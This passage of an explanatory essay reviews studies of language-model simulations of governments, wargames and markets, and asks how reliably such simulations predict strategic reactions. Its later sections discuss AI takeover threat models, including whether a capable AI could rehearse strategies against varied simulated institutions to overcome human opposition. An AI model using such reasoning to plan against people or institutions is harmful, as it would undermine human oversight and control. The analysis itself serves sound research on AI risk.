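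Le and colleagues also tested whether simulating each party separately helps. A single model that considered all the parties at once scored 0.77 on who gains and who loses. Separate agents scored 0.65, rising to 0.70 after three rounds of messages. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, 13 agents argued for ten rounds. Across two models, they changed their positions only 14 times in 760 opportunities. A negotiator can't use agents that so rarely change position to find out which argument would win over a real opponent.

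In another version, the agents could form coalitions, and none of the 77 they formed included both an American and a Chinese party. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, so neither result is a forecast of whether the two sides would cooperate.

### Wargames with people and with models

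Early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models made wargames more "rational" but also increased the use of nuclear weapons in them, according to a history cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's own experiment, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team and its discussion.

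The test found no reliable difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the test could have missed some differences, but the results give no sign that the newer models were closer to the experts.

The simulated discussions were much less realistic than the choices. The simulated experts rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues also tried describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, but the team's decisions did not change significantly in either case. Rehearsing with these models would therefore reveal little about how a change of ministers or generals might affect the response.

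The experts' game had two moves, but a team's first decision did not affect the situation it faced in the second. The game therefore tested two separate decisions rather than a chain of reactions.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with groups of students in four crisis exercises. Each group played one country or organisation and chose an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options. In three of the exercises, the groups discussed the results and chose again. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students.

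| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the number of options, so the models did little or no better than chance in the second round. Some of the decline occurred because the fourth exercise, about a wildfire, had the highest agreement but only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. Only one group of students played each role, so there is no way to tell how often two groups of people would have agreed.

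Other studies have models play only against each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 conflict games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81% of those with more players and 42.5% of those in which the players could communicate. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. These differences are in the direction theories of conflict predict, but the models may have learned the theories from their training data. Without human players, the study can't show whether the rates are realistic.

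Small changes to a scenario can also reverse the results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. A planner that had rehearsed against GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have been poorly prepared for its behavior under time pressure. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing. Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool for studying strategy, but only if researchers check them against what they know about human reasoning.

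### The same agents under different rules

A simulated institution also has rules about who acts first, who can see what and how individual choices become a decision. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, measured how much these rules matter in a small market. Four buyers valued a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50. Four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The highest possible total gain is 120, reached when the three buyers who value the product most trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs.

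Chupilkin kept these numbers and the basic instructions the same and changed only the way the agents traded:

- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- In a posted-bid market, the buyers set the prices instead.
- In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer, make their own or pass.
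- In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price.

The table shows the gain as a percentage of the maximum.

| Rules | Average | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted-offer market | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
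| Posted-bid market | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The rules cause some of the loss, because random pairing can match a keen buyer with an expensive seller. Even traders who named their true values and costs would achieve only 84% on average. The agents averaged 56.4%, so they lost more by naming cautious prices than through the pairing. Gemini achieved 81.0%, which is close to the limit.

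Who benefited also depended on the rules. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers set the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did. In both markets, the side that set the prices made generous offers.

A planner that models a parliament or a regulator with the wrong procedure could therefore get the wrong result even if every simulated member behaves realistically. The choice of language model can matter just as much. Gemini had the best result under two sets of rules and by far the worst under another. Chupilkin did not run the markets with people, so the experiment shows how sensitive such simulations are to the rules and the language model, but not which version is closest to human behaviour.

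### Ten reactions in a row

Suppose a strategy works only if ten reactions all turn out as predicted, and each prediction has an 85% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

A planner can do better if it can respond to surprises. Suppose it has an even chance of repairing each step that goes wrong. A step then goes well 85% of the time without a repair and another 7.5% after one, for a total of 92.5%. The chance of getting through all ten steps rises to about 46%, again assuming errors and repairs are independent.

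| Accuracy of each prediction | All ten right | Half of the surprises repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 26% |
| 85% | 20% | 46% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% |

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because a simulator that mispredicts a government once is likely to mispredict it again. Suppose the simulator is 95% accurate in half of all situations and 75% accurate in the other half, and every step of a given plan falls in the same kind of situation. Its average accuracy is still 85%, but the chance that all ten predictions are right is now 33%, or 52% with repairs. Clustered errors make complete success more likely on average, but they also leave some plans with very little chance of success, and the planner may be unable to identify them.

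The 85% figure is also only an example. No study has measured this accuracy for an institution's reactions to a strategy, let alone one that a search selected.

### Why a rehearsed strategy might still work

Some writers on AI takeover expect a sufficiently capable system to be very good at strategy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists strategizing, which includes forecasting and planning for distant goals, among the abilities that could let an AI system overcome intelligent opposition. This argument concerns what such a system might be able to do and does not depend on how accurate present simulators are.

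A strategy can succeed even if some predictions are wrong. If only four of the ten reactions matter, 85% accuracy on each gives a 52% chance of success instead of 20%. To find strategies that depend on few reactions, a planner can rehearse each candidate against many different simulated institutions and keep the candidates that rarely fail, much as domain randomization does for robots. Chupilkin recommends varying the rules of a simulation as a standard check, which would at least reveal which strategies work only under one procedure.

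Taking small steps lets a planner find errors before they do much harm. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes how the researchers spent about 16 months developing a simulation with a university's emergency team, which wanted to prepare for an evacuation during the graduation ceremony. The simulation eventually included 13,000 agents who moved around and exchanged information. The researchers began with scenarios that the team could compare with reality. Early versions, though imperfect, prompted team members to explain things about people's roles and relationships that nobody had written down.

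The university used the results to improve volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans. The team used the simulation to explore possible problems rather than to forecast what a crowd would do. The case is good evidence that rehearsal can help people prepare, but the team did not have to rely on a particular sequence of reactions, and Li and colleagues do not report a real evacuation that tested the plans.

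Simulators may also improve. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the best model's answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's were before this training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. In GPS-Bench, training a small model on past cases raised its score on identifying who gains and who loses, from 0.60 to 0.72.

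In both cases the improvement came from data on human or institutional behaviour. More capable general models do not reliably bring the same benefit, as Zhou and colleagues found for simulated customers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that models tend to become more deterministic as they become more capable, so they may reproduce less of the variety in human behaviour. In July 2025, Stanford University quoted the researcher Jacy Anthis as saying that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. The 2026 results are too mixed to show whether that has happened for strategic interaction.

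### Why it might fail

The most dangerous crises have the least data. Simulated organisations in GPS-Bench were most realistic where the public record was dense, and less realistic for firms and regulators, whose behaviour is less well documented or depends more on their own judgement. An unprecedented crisis has no record, and although a planner could test its simulator on older crises, there are few of them. If the simulator were right about nine out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 55% to almost 100%.

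Much of the relevant information is also private. Le and colleagues acknowledge that public records cover lobbying, lawsuits and official statements better than private negotiation. In their simulation of one US research programme, NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other. Both actually contributed to the programme, but the record shows separate commitments to the government, not a deal between them. A strategy that depended on such a deal could have failed even though the simulation identified the right participants.

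Simulators can share mistakes, as the networks in an ensemble can. If three simulators each mispredict 15% of reactions independently, all three will be wrong about only 0.3% of reactions. If they share every error, all three will be wrong about 15%, and their agreement will give the planner false confidence. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share some errors.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) compares fifteen studies of people and language models in strategic games. The models were usually fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the choices that game theory recommends. A plan that relied on a fair response could therefore work with several models and fail with people. In the Taiwan wargame, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Solopova and colleagues found only slightly more agreement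 among the models alone (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement) than among the models and students together (0.39). Shared errors are therefore a concern, but the models are far from identical.

Long plans are another weakness, because a planner with a poor model can plan safely only over a short horizon. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the real world is so unpredictable that extra computing power brings diminishing returns over long horizons. An AI system's advantage over people would therefore be smaller in long-term strategy than in short, well-defined tasks. The low agreement in the second round of the student exercises fits this view, but two rounds are very little evidence about plans that take years. The argument is also weaker if a planner can keep revising its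 strategy as events unfold.

People and institutions may also change their behaviour in response to a strategy, as investors did after researchers published ways to predict stock returns.

Finally, some moves cannot be retried. Engineers can put a robot back at its starting position, and researchers can test a trained policy on a small group of people before using it more widely. A government can likewise try several messages in a public information campaign and drop the ones that fail. But it can't repeat an ultimatum or a military strike under the same conditions, and a surprise may leave no time for a repair. Without repairs, the chance of success in the example of ten reactions falls from 46% back to 20%. The simulator's errors also become apparent only after the planner has acted on its predictions.
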